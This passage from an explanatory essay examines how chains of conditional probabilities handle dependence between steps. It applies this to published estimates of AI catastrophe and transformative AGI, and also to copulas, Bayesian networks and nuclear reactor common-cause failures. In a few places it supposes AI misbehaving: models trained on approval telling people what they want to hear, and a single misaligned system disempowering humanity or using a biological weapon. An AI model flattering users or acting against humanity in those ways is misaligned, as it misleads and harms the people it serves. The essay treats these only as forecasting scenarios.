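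0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 7.8 percent

This is three times the published figure but still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Dependence among the last three steps can't close that gap, because the chance of reaching them is only 0.9 × 0.3 = 27 percent. Anyone who wants a higher total has to dispute the 70 percent for ordinary training.

Harms does dispute it. He thinks that no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He argues that training a model on people's approval teaches it to tell them what they want to hear, so slaveholders who trained a model this way would get one that defended slavery.

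Suppose a critic who shares this view gives ordinary training a 10 percent chance of working instead of 70, and leaves the other four numbers alone. The product is again 7.8 percent. A reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell whether the critic had allowed for dependence between steps or had disagreed about one of them. Making both changes gives 23 percent.

Steps can also be linked through the people who predicted them. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right, in which case each protection after the first has a 95 percent chance of failing. Otherwise his own numbers are right. The chance of catastrophe is then:

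0.9 × (0.1 × 0.95⁴ + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 9.7 percent

In this example, if ordinary training and better methods both fail, the probability that the pessimists are right rises from 10 to 53 percent. The chance that near-misses also fail to save humanity should then be 69 percent instead of 40. But if Bentham's Bulldog had already allowed for the pessimists when he chose 40 percent, this correction would count the same doubt twice. His statement that the numbers are conditional isn't enough to show whether he did.

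### What exactly has failed?

To condition on a failure, a forecaster has to know what failed. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog referred to ordinary training as RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kind of answers that human judges prefer. Harms put the chance that developers would make meaningful use of RLHF to build superintelligence at less than 70 percent, before considering whether it would work. But a commenter on Harms's LessWrong reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, pointed out that the blogger had used the term loosely for current methods in general. Harms conceded that much of his argument about this step might therefore fail.

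The wording also affects the next step. If only RLHF has failed, many other existing methods could still work. If every current method has failed, researchers need something new, and 70 percent looks more optimistic.

Harms also had to ask what period the first step covered. The 10 percent was the chance that nobody builds such AI until the very distant future, and it included the chance of a global ban. Harms hopes for a ban, but he objected to treating one as a reason for a low estimate when people still have to decide whether to adopt it.

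He then named several alternative routes to catastrophe. People could use an obedient AI to commit mass murder, or humanity could gradually lose its power to AI competitors without any single disaster. Bentham's Bulldog had given a separate probability of about 8 percent to AI destroying or disempowering humanity in ways other than misalignment, so leaving misuse out of his 2.6 percent estimate wasn't a mistake. If the two estimates don't overlap, his total is between 10 and 11 percent.

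A different route does belong in the 2.6 percent. In Harms's rewording of the five steps, which Bentham's Bulldog agreed was accurate, ordinary training succeeds if it aligns "the large majority" of dangerous systems. But a single hostile system might be able to defeat everyone, perhaps with a biological weapon, even if all the others were safe. Ordinary training succeeds in 63 percent of the futures in this chain, so a 5 percent chance of this happening in those futures would add about 3 percentage points and more than double the estimate.

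### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a longer chain in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

| Step (by 2043) | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of every step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
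| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| An hour of human-equivalent work costs under $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots are widely available | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
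| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying any ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. But they explain more fully than Bentham's Bulldog how they tried to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy. Their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, describes how their conditional probabilities differ from unconditional ones. If the world is on its way to transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than they otherwise would. They also expect higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics, and a lower risk of natural pandemics.

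This is better evidence of conditioning than a bare statement, because readers can check whether each change goes in a sensible direction. They still can't check its size, since the summary gives only the conditional numbers. For example, they can't tell whether the 46 percent for chips and power would have been 10 percent or 40 percent without conditioning on the earlier steps.

One commenter objected that multiplying is valid only for independent steps, but it is also valid when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Others looked for steps where the conditioning had failed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave war a 30 percent chance of derailing progress, largely because China might invade Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. But this step assumes that the world has already expanded chip production massively, and a commenter argued that Taiwan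 would then matter much less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that today's distribution of factories might have influenced them too much. Halving the risk from war, however, raises the product only from 0.40 to 0.49 percent.

They had a better answer to a similar complaint about depressions. They had assumed a 10 percent chance of a depression over 20 years, which is roughly the historical rate. A commenter thought a depression much less likely in a world where AI was already doing a large share of the work. They replied that an AGI can't speed up the construction of the factories and power plants that people need to create it. A forecaster can assume help only from what would exist while they are being built, such as expensive AGI or better specialised programs.

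The word "conditional" also had two meanings in the discussion. If the first five steps have literally happened, transformative AGI exists and no war can prevent it. A commenter noticed that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still multiplied by the chances of avoiding five kinds of disruption. They explained that the first five probabilities assume no disruption, and the last five apply to a world that would otherwise develop transformative AGI. That chain makes sense, but few readers would have guessed it from the words "conditional on prior steps".

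Another commenter found that the same evidence was used in several steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that AGI will learn quickly. But they also believe that the algorithms of 2023 were inadequate and that computers were far too weak, and either problem alone could explain the slow progress. The step about learning assumes that researchers have found the right algorithms, so the record of cars with the wrong ones is a much weaker reason for doubt there.

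### When strength in one area makes up for weakness in another

Paul Christiano thought this chain required far too many things, though he had used a five-claim chain of his own against Yudkowsky in 2013. He compared it to estimating whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average as if all five had to be above average. If the quantities are independent and each follows a bell curve, the sum has a 50 percent chance of being above average, while the chance that all five will be is 1/2⁵, or about 3 percent.

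Each 50 percent in this example is a correct conditional probability, because the quantities are independent. Their product is the correct probability that every step succeeds, but the goal can be reached even if some steps fail. In AI, a shortfall in one area makes the goal harder to reach without ruling it out, because progress in another area can compensate. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips developers need, and a more capable system can do useful work with a clumsier robot.

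Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had considered a wide range of computing needs before settling on a single probability. Christiano accepted that their step about cost allows for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, and called part of his own criticism unfair. He still couldn't tell what the separate steps meant. A forecaster can't judge whether the world has "enough" chips, for example, without knowing how good the algorithms are.

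Another commenter kept all ten numbers but added some alternative routes. An international race to build AGI could speed up progress, as could a surge of investment or scientific breakthroughs by a superhuman but expensive AI. The commenter supposed that each had a 5 percent chance of putting the world back on track, which makes the chance of at least one about 14 percent. The first five steps have a 1 percent chance of happening and the last five have a 38 percent chance, so the total is:

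0.01 × 0.38 + 0.99 × 0.14 ≈ 14.2 percent

That is more than thirty times the published figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that they hadn't given these scenarios an explicit probability, and said that doing so would be very reasonable. But almost all of the 14.2 percent comes from three numbers that the commenter simply assumed. If each were 1 percent, the total would be about 3 percent. The commenter also recognised that if the first five steps are as unlikely as the paper claims, most futures miss the goal by decades, and a lucky event would rarely make up that much time.

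Sanders told Christiano that the low result came from uncertainty about the future, and that Christiano was taking the more confident position. Each step is uncertain, but someone who was simply unsure about the date would give a much higher number than 0.4 percent.

### The ten steps in late 2026

The strongest evidence since 2023 is about software. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

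AI has also begun to do AI research, though unevenly. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent when writing code to serve models to users.

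Forecasters have accordingly moved their dates earlier. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gives a minimal form of AGI a better than even chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

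These are still forecasts, and the AI Futures Project based its forecast mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one company. But the step only requires the algorithms to exist by 2043, so 60 percent now looks much too low.

The step about learning is partly settled. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared an AI model with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best human attempt on each task. But it could run its experiments on a computer, and Sanders was more worried about jobs like teaching children to swim, which AI might have to learn from slow feedback in the physical world.

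The step about cost had the lowest probability in the chain, 16 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and centred their range for early AGI on roughly that amount. A leading AI chip in 2023 could do about 10¹⁵, so a single artificial worker would have needed at least 100,000 of them. Today's models do a lot of professional work with far less computing power. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and it couldn't have served them if each conversation had required 100,000 chips.

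In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that lowering their estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 percent. That change alone would raise the product to between 0.6 and 0.9 percent. The cost of replacing a worker is still unclear. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in late 2026, which meets the limit of $25 an hour only if the AI did at least 96 hours of human work each day.

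All this evidence comes from work on computers, so the step about robots remains open. Sanders argued in 2023 that robot bodies weren't good enough for most human jobs, even with human-level AI in control. If they had been good enough, he thought, companies would already have been paying people around the world a dollar an hour to operate them remotely.

Chip production is growing fast, but it is hard to say whether it will be enough. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Higher prices can also raise revenue, and the number of chips needed depends on how much computing each artificial worker uses.

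The steps about disruption remain unresolved until transformative AGI arrives, though nothing had derailed AI development by late 2026. Strict regulation didn't look imminent in the United States. Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) that President Trump had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". An economic crisis was a more visible danger. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the Bank considered AI financing increasingly complex and opaque. The commenter in 2023 had expected progress towards AGI to make a depression less likely, but a debt-funded boom could make one more likely.

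### Wrong inputs or neglected dependence?

Later steps depend on when earlier ones happen, as well as whether they do. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come near the end of the period. A war that delayed it by a few years could then push it past 2043. Sanders acknowledged that such events would be much less of a threat if AGI came early and left time to recover.

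Suppose the 62 percent risk of disruption is spread evenly over 20 years. If the world needs only four more years to reach transformative AGI, the chance of avoiding disruption until then is 82 percent instead of 38. Even that is too pessimistic for a forecast about 2043, because a project due in 2030 could be delayed by five years and still finish before 2043.

The next table separates the effect of the first three steps (algorithms, learning and cost) from that of the other seven. The revised probabilities are invented. Those for the first three steps rise from 60, 40 and 16 percent to 95, 80 and 70 percent. Those for robots and chip production rise to 85 percent each, and the chance of avoiding all five disruptions rises to 80 percent.

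| | Last seven steps as published | Last seven steps revised |
|---|---|---|
| First three steps as published | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| First three steps revised | 5.5% | 31% |

Revising the first three steps multiplies the estimate by about 14, while revising the other seven multiplies it by between 5 and 6. On these numbers, the original estimate was low mainly because its probabilities for AI software were too low, and only partly because its later probabilities didn't fully reflect how much success at the early steps would help. The 2.2 percent that comes from revising only the last seven steps is also hard to justify, because the best reason for raising their probabilities is that the first three seem likely to happen early.

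An AI catastrophe may not require all ten steps. One commenter pointed out that expensive AI without robot bodies could still be dangerous. Dropping the cost limit and the robots raises the published estimate from 0.4 to 4 percent, and also dropping the expansion of chips and power raises it to 9 percent. These increases come entirely from changing the outcome being estimated, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the remaining probabilities.

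## How can a model represent dependence between steps?

A model can calculate the conditional probabilities in a chain from judgements that are easier to make.

### A shared factor with a few values

The simplest model includes one factor that affects every step. Suppose a theatre company can open its new play on time only if the set, costumes and lighting are all ready. All three depend on a newly hired producer, who may be good, average or poor. The manager estimates how likely each kind of producer is, then how likely each step is to be done on time in each case.

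| | Good producer (30% likely) | Average producer (50%) | Poor producer (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set ready | 95% | 80% | 40% | 76.5% |
| Costumes ready | 95% | 85% | 50% | 81% |
| Lighting ready | 90% | 75% | 45% | 73.5% |
| All three | 81% | 51% | 9% | 52% |

To fill in the bottom row, she multiplies down each of the first three columns and then averages the results:

0.3 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.09 ≈ 52 percent

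Multiplying the three marginal probabilities in the last column would give 46 percent. The model also supplies the conditional probabilities that she would otherwise have had to guess. The costumes' chance of being ready rises from 81 to 85 percent if the set is ready, and the lighting's chance rises from 73.5 to 79 percent if both are ready.

Multiplying down a column is valid only if the steps are independent once the manager knows what kind of producer she has. To test this, she can suppose that the producer is good and ask whether learning that the set was ready would still change her estimate for the lighting. If a drivers' strike could delay both, her estimate would change, and she needs to add the strike as a second factor. With three kinds of producer, each with or without a strike, the table has six columns.

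### Shared and private scores

Sometimes a forecaster believes that the steps are linked but can't name the cause. The one-factor Gaussian model gives each step a score made of a shared part, Z, and a private part, E:

score = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × E

All steps share the same Z, but each has its own E. Z and the E values are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep each score's standard deviation at 1 and make the correlation between any two scores equal to ρ. A step succeeds if its score is above a threshold, which the forecaster sets to match the step's marginal probability. The threshold is 0 for a 50 percent step and −1.28 for a 90 percent step, because 90 percent of draws are above −1.28.

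A computer can then estimate the joint probability as follows:

1. Draw one value of Z.
2. Draw a separate E for each step and calculate the scores.
3. Record whether every score is above its threshold.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times and find the share of runs in which every step succeeded.

With that many runs, an estimate of about 14 percent is typically off by only 0.1 percentage points.

There is also a formula. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal draw is below x, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. If the shared part has the value z, a step with marginal probability p succeeds with probability:

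Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ))

The joint probability is the product of these probabilities for all the steps, averaged over every possible z. This is the theatre manager's method with infinitely many columns. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) also proves a more general formula by fixing the shared part, multiplying and averaging. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) uses the equal-correlation version to study loans that default together.

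For six steps at 50 percent with a correlation of 0.5, the probability that all succeed is exactly 1/7. The shared and private parts have equal weight, so a score is positive when E is greater than −Z. Because the bell curve is symmetric, −Z is another draw from it. All six steps therefore succeed exactly when −Z is the smallest of seven independent draws, which has a probability of 1/7. The tennis player's six wins have the same probability because, with these numbers, the model gives every step the same unknown success rate, with all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely.

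*Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives exact formulas for two and three scores, which fit the same pattern. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that two steps both succeed is 1/3, and the chance that three all succeed is 1/4.

| Correlation between scores | Six steps at 50% | Six steps at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 78% |
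| 1 | 50% | 90% |

Correlation also changes how fast the joint probability falls as a chain gets longer. If the steps are independent and equally likely, doubling their number squares the joint probability. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex* (2020) proves that for n steps that each have a 50 percent chance, with a correlation ρ above 0.5, the joint probability falls roughly in proportion to n^(1 − 1/ρ). At a correlation of 0.8, doubling a long chain therefore lowers its probability by only about a sixth.

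A forecaster can give each step its own weight on the shared part, Z, to reflect how sensitive that step is to it. A negative weight means that a change in Z that helps the other steps hurts this one.

### Drawing uncertain probabilities together

Forecasters are often unsure of each step's probability and give a range instead. A simulation can draw one value from each range, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. If it draws the values independently, the average product equals the product of the averages, so the ranges make no difference to the final probability. If high values tend to be drawn with other high values, and low with low, the average product is higher.

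Suppose the probability of one step could be 20, 50 or 80 percent, and that of another could be 30, 60 or 90 percent. Pairing low with low and high with high gives products of 6, 30 and 72 percent, which average 36 percent. Pairing low with high gives 18, 30 and 24 percent, which average 24 percent. If every pairing is equally likely, the average is 30 percent, which is the product of the two steps' average probabilities, 50 and 60 percent.

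Re-pairing values in this way is the basis of a method that Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, developed for computer models of a nuclear waste store in salt. The rock's hydraulic properties affect how soon groundwater reaches the waste, but modellers typically drew such inputs as if they were independent. Iman and Conover's method has three stages:

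1. Draw a list of values for each input separately.
2. Build a second table of numbers with the desired correlations.
3. Reorder each list so that its largest value sits where the second table has its largest number in that column, and so on down to the smallest.

The Iman-Conover method changes only which values go together, so each input keeps exactly the values that the modeller drew for it. The resulting correlations approximately match the intended ones. When Iman and Conover tried the method on 15 inputs with 100 values each, the largest error among the 105 correlations was about 0.04. SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021) describes the version that they published in a journal in 1982, and the US Department of Energy's *Compliance Recertification Application 2009* for a nuclear waste site cites it.

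A copula, which is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, can also represent dependence between steps. Sklar's theorem guarantees that a copula exists for any joint distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) recommends copulas for processes in which AI does some of the work, such as a delivery business's process of forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and taking them to customers. The modeller chooses a distribution for each stage and then a copula to link them. With a Gaussian copula, a computer draws correlated scores as in the one-factor model, turns each score into a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the stage's own distribution.

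### Two camps of experts

When the ranges come from a panel of experts, the simplest way to preserve the links is to keep each expert's answers together. Suppose half of a panel gives 90 percent at each of four steps, and the other half gives 30 percent. The first camp's answers multiply to 66 percent and the second camp's to 0.8 percent, so the average is:

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 33 percent

A simulation that picks an expert at random for each step gives an average of only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13 percent. Most of its runs mix experts from different camps, as this table shows.

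| Answers of 90% among the four | Share of runs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 0.8% |
| One | 4/16 | 2.4% |
| Two | 6/16 | 7.3% |
| Three | 4/16 | 22% |
| All four | 1/16 | 66% |

In 14 of 16 runs, the product combines one camp's estimates for some steps with the other camp's estimates for the rest, which is a view neither camp holds. The 33 percent figure is correct if one camp is right about every step and both camps are equally likely to be the right one. The 13 percent figure assumes that whether a camp is right about one step is unrelated to whether it is right about another. If the camps disagree because of one basic belief, such as how fast a technology will improve, 33 percent is closer to the truth.

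Keeping the camps separate also makes the conditional probabilities rise from one step to the next. The first step has a 60 percent chance of success. Each success is evidence that the more confident camp is right, so the next three steps have chances of 75, 84 and 88 percent, each assuming that all the earlier steps succeeded.

### Froolow's estimate of 1.6 percent

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), which he also posted online under the name Froolow, mixed answers from different people as part of its method. It put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, assuming that someone builds AGI, and this low estimate has been much discussed. The essay won a third prize of $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, though the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy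 AI Worldviews Contest*).

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. He asked for six conditional probabilities based on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that AGI would be invented, set no deadline, and excluded catastrophes that people cause deliberately. The average answers ranged from 57 percent, for AI growing powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97 percent, for strong incentives to build it. The product of the six averages was 18.7 percent, while the respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2 percent.

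A simulation then created 5,000 imaginary respondents. For each one, it picked a real answer to each of the six questions at random, regardless of whose answers it had picked for the other questions, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3 percent, and roughly one in twenty was 50 percent or more. To get 1.6 percent, Bates converted each product to odds, took the geometric mean of those odds, and converted the result back to a probability.

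Readers objected that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. Bates accepted this as the strongest argument against his estimate, and he had already called the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" in his essay. But he knew of no strong theoretical case that particular steps were correlated. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, but he thought most of the correlation involved the question about how hard alignment is. He had also merged some steps to leave four, which hardly changed the geometric mean.

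One reader suggested a better test, multiplying each real respondent's own six answers together and comparing the products with the imaginary respondents'. Bates did this and reported the following figures.

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers picked separately | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Some respondents had skipped questions, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but separating people's answers cut the ordinary average by almost half, which suggests that the correlations were substantial. Bates replied that an error of this size wouldn't undermine a conclusion about orders of magnitude.

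In both rows of the table, switching from the ordinary average to the geometric mean of odds lowers the answer by a factor of six or more. The low estimate of 1.6 percent therefore depends mostly on that switch and less on the assumption of independence.

If the different numbers are the probabilities of an event in different possible states of the world, their ordinary average gives the event's overall probability. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk of a catastrophe is 3 or 33 percent. Before the toss the risk is 18 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 11 percent. Someone who bet against the catastrophe at 11 percent would lose money on average.

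The geometric mean makes more sense for pooling forecasts from people who have different evidence about the same question. Readers pointed to two large comparisons in which it had been more accurate than the ordinary average. But this supports pooling the respondents' own totals, which gives 2.3 percent, rather than the totals of hypothetical respondents. The 1.6 percent result also depends heavily on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7 percent when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question.

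Bates borrowed his method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), who asked in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* how surprised we should be to see no alien civilisations. In a simplified example, they multiplied nine factors of 0.1 to get a chance of one in a billion. They then let each factor be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The average product stays at one in a billion, but the geometric mean of the products is about 16 times lower.

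That difference matters for a galaxy with billions of stars, because every star shares the same unknown factors. If a few possible values of those factors would produce many civilisations, the average number can be high even when the galaxy is quite likely to be empty. An AI catastrophe can happen to humanity only once, so the ordinary average already gives its probability.

Bates cared more about the spread of the results than about any average. He compared the situation to a house with a 10 percent yearly risk of fire. If the true risk is either 1 or 50 percent, depending on which electrician did the wiring, the owner should find out who did it. That is good advice, but the survey can't show that about half of all possible worlds are nearly safe. One respondent might answer 50 percent because they think alignment is either very easy or very hard, and another because they think everything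 depends on luck, but their answers would look the same in the simulation.

### Bayesian networks

One shared factor can't represent every kind of dependence. Suppose the theatre's electricians can't hang the lights until the set is up. A late set then delays the lighting even if the producer is excellent.

A Bayesian network can represent dependence between steps. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain event and an arrow from each event to the ones it directly affects. The forecaster estimates the probability of each event for every combination of results at the nodes that point to it. The joint probability of a full set of results is the product of the matching conditional probabilities. This is the chain rule, except that each event's probability is conditioned only on its direct influences instead of on all earlier events.

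In the theatre's network, arrows run from the producer to the set, the costumes and the lighting, and from the set to the lighting. The manager needs six probabilities for the lighting, one for each combination of the kind of producer and whether the set is ready or late. She could also add a node for opening night, with arrows from all three steps, and include the chance that the play opens with borrowed costumes, an alternative route that a chain leaves out.

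A network also shows how news about one step should change the probabilities of the others. In the original theatre model, learning that the costumes are late raises the chance that the producer is poor from 20 to 53 percent, which lowers the chance that the set is ready from 76.5 to 60 percent.

Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities a forecaster has to estimate. A complete forecast for six steps that can each succeed or fail needs 63 probabilities. If one factor with two values accounts for all the dependence between the steps, the forecaster needs only 13, one for the factor and two for each step. But leaving out an arrow means assuming that one event doesn't directly affect another, and a wrong assumption can distort the answer just as a wrong probability can.

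A Markov chain is enough when what happens next depends only on the current situation. Perrier suggests using one for a system that moves between normal operation, minor failure and breakdown. The modeller estimates the probability of each move. A new AI component might change these probabilities, making minor failures rarer but sudden breakdowns more likely.

A model can also link steps through their timing. In a later essay, Bates fixed each step at its average probability, which gave a 9.8 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He then simulated when the steps would happen and included the possibility that researchers would solve alignment before a catastrophe, which lowered the risk to 6.7 percent. In such a model, anything that delays the catastrophe also gives researchers more time to prevent it.

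### Where do the correlations come from?

Few people have any feeling for the correlation between two hidden scores. It isn't even the correlation between the successes themselves, which is only 1/3 for two steps at 50 percent when their scores have a correlation of 0.5. It is easier to ask how likely the second step would be if the first had succeeded. If the answer is q, and both steps have a marginal probability of 50 percent, the correlation between their scores is:

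ρ = sin(π × (q − 0.5)), with the angle in radians

An answer of 60 percent implies a correlation of 0.31, and 75 percent implies 0.71. But this question has the same weakness as the chain, because people may adjust too little when they only imagine a success.

Six steps have 15 pairs, and correlations guessed separately for each pair can contradict one another. For example, if one step has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. *The Iman-Conover Method*, part of the documentation for the software package aggregate, advises users to check an estimated set of correlations before using it. The instructions for *cornode*, a program that applies the method, add that it can't always match the requested correlations exactly, so users should check the result as well.

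A forecaster who isn't sure which correlation to use can try several. For six steps at 50 percent each, correlations from 0.2 to 0.8 give joint probabilities from 5.5 to 27 percent. That range is wide, but all of it is well above the 1.6 percent that results from assuming independence.

### When a bell curve is the wrong shape

Two models can give the same probability that both steps in any pair succeed, but different probabilities that all the steps succeed. Suppose there is a 1/3 chance that a single coin toss decides every step, and otherwise each step has its own toss. Any two steps then have a 1/3 chance of both succeeding, just as in the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.5. But the chance that all six succeed is 18 percent, compared with 14 percent in the Gaussian model. For 20 steps, the chances are 17 percent and 5 percent.

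The Gaussian model also makes rare events look almost unrelated. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance and a correlation of 0.5, the success of one raises the chance of the other to 67 percent. With the same correlation, one success raises the chance of the other only to 13 percent if each step has a 1 percent chance, and only to about 2 percent if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. That may be far too low if rare successes usually have the same cause.

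Other copulas keep a stronger link at the extremes. A t-copula divides all the scores in a run by the same random number, so in some runs they are all unusually large or small. Perrier also lists the Clayton copula, which links unusually low values most strongly, and the Gumbel copula, which links unusually high ones most strongly. Choosing between these copulas requires either many records of extreme cases, which forecasters of unprecedented events don't have, or a good understanding of what could cause such cases.

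### Adding correlation to conditional probabilities

All these corrections assume that the probabilities don't already include the dependence. The tennis club's six conditional probabilities, for example, multiply to the correct 14 percent. If a club member enters them as marginal probabilities in the Gaussian model with a correlation of 0.5, the answer rises to 33 percent.

A forecaster can't always avoid this double counting by starting from marginal probabilities. In Carlsmith's chain, AI systems permanently disempower humanity only after they have done enormous damage, so it makes little sense to estimate the probability of disempowerment regardless of whether the earlier steps happen. Instead, she can choose a factor that affects several steps and estimate the conditional probabilities separately for each value of that factor. She then multiplies the probabilities for each value and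 averages the products.

Keeping each expert's answers together works in the same way, so it is legitimate even when all the answers are conditional. Each expert's product includes the dependence that expert sees between the steps, and averaging the products allows for doubt about which expert is right. But if an expert has already moved towards the other camp's numbers to allow for that doubt, averaging the camps counts the doubt twice.

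## How do safety engineers treat steps that fail together?

A nuclear reactor has several safeguards against the same accident, so that if one pump or valve fails, another can do its job. A disaster therefore requires several failures at once. If those failures tend to happen together, multiplying their marginal probabilities makes the disaster look too rare. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause, such as a fire or a bad maintenance procedure, disables several parts.

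Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, give the example of an accident that needs three independent events, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of the accident is then one in a million. Engineers would also get plenty of warning, because in 10,000 situations where the accident could happen, each event would occur about 100 times, while the chance of even one accident would be 1 percent. If the events share a common cause, all three can occur together the first time anything goes wrong.

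### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1953 the head of statistics at Hanford, a site that made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, proposed estimating the probability of a reactor disaster by examining each event in a "chain of events" separately and then combining the results. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that General Electric, which ran the site, realised within eight months that this wouldn't give realistic numbers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and engineers lacked each other's expertise.

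In the 1960s nuclear engineers took up fault trees, which missile engineers were already using. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in October 1975, used fault trees. It was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear reactors, meaning an estimate of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.

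The study allowed for linked failures. For moderately dependent human errors, it used the geometric mean of two joint probabilities, one assuming independence and the other assuming complete dependence. If three errors each have a 1 percent chance, their joint probability is 1 in a million if they are independent, and 1 in 100 if the first always leads to the other two. The geometric mean is 1 in 10,000.

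Seven months before the study came out, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. The plant had violated rules for keeping those systems' cables apart. Seven of the eleven valves that relieve pressure in the reactor failed early, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

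The study calculated the chance that the last four valves would have failed sooner, when the danger would have been greater. It treated the failure as a random event that takes five and a half hours on average, which gives a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure. But Lewis and colleagues point out that the four valves shared an air tank, which had run out of air after frequent use. The same formula would give a car that used up a full tank of fuel in 250 miles about a 14 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

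Lewis and colleagues considered the study's general method sound but its treatment of common causes inadequate. They couldn't tell whether its probability for a melted reactor core was too low or too high. Neglecting common causes could make it too low. But the study had also often used regulators' pessimistic assumptions and given little credit to workers' ability to improvise, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done, and both choices could make it too high. Similarly, someone who finds neglected dependence in a forecast's chain of steps has found one error, but other errors may push the final number the other way.

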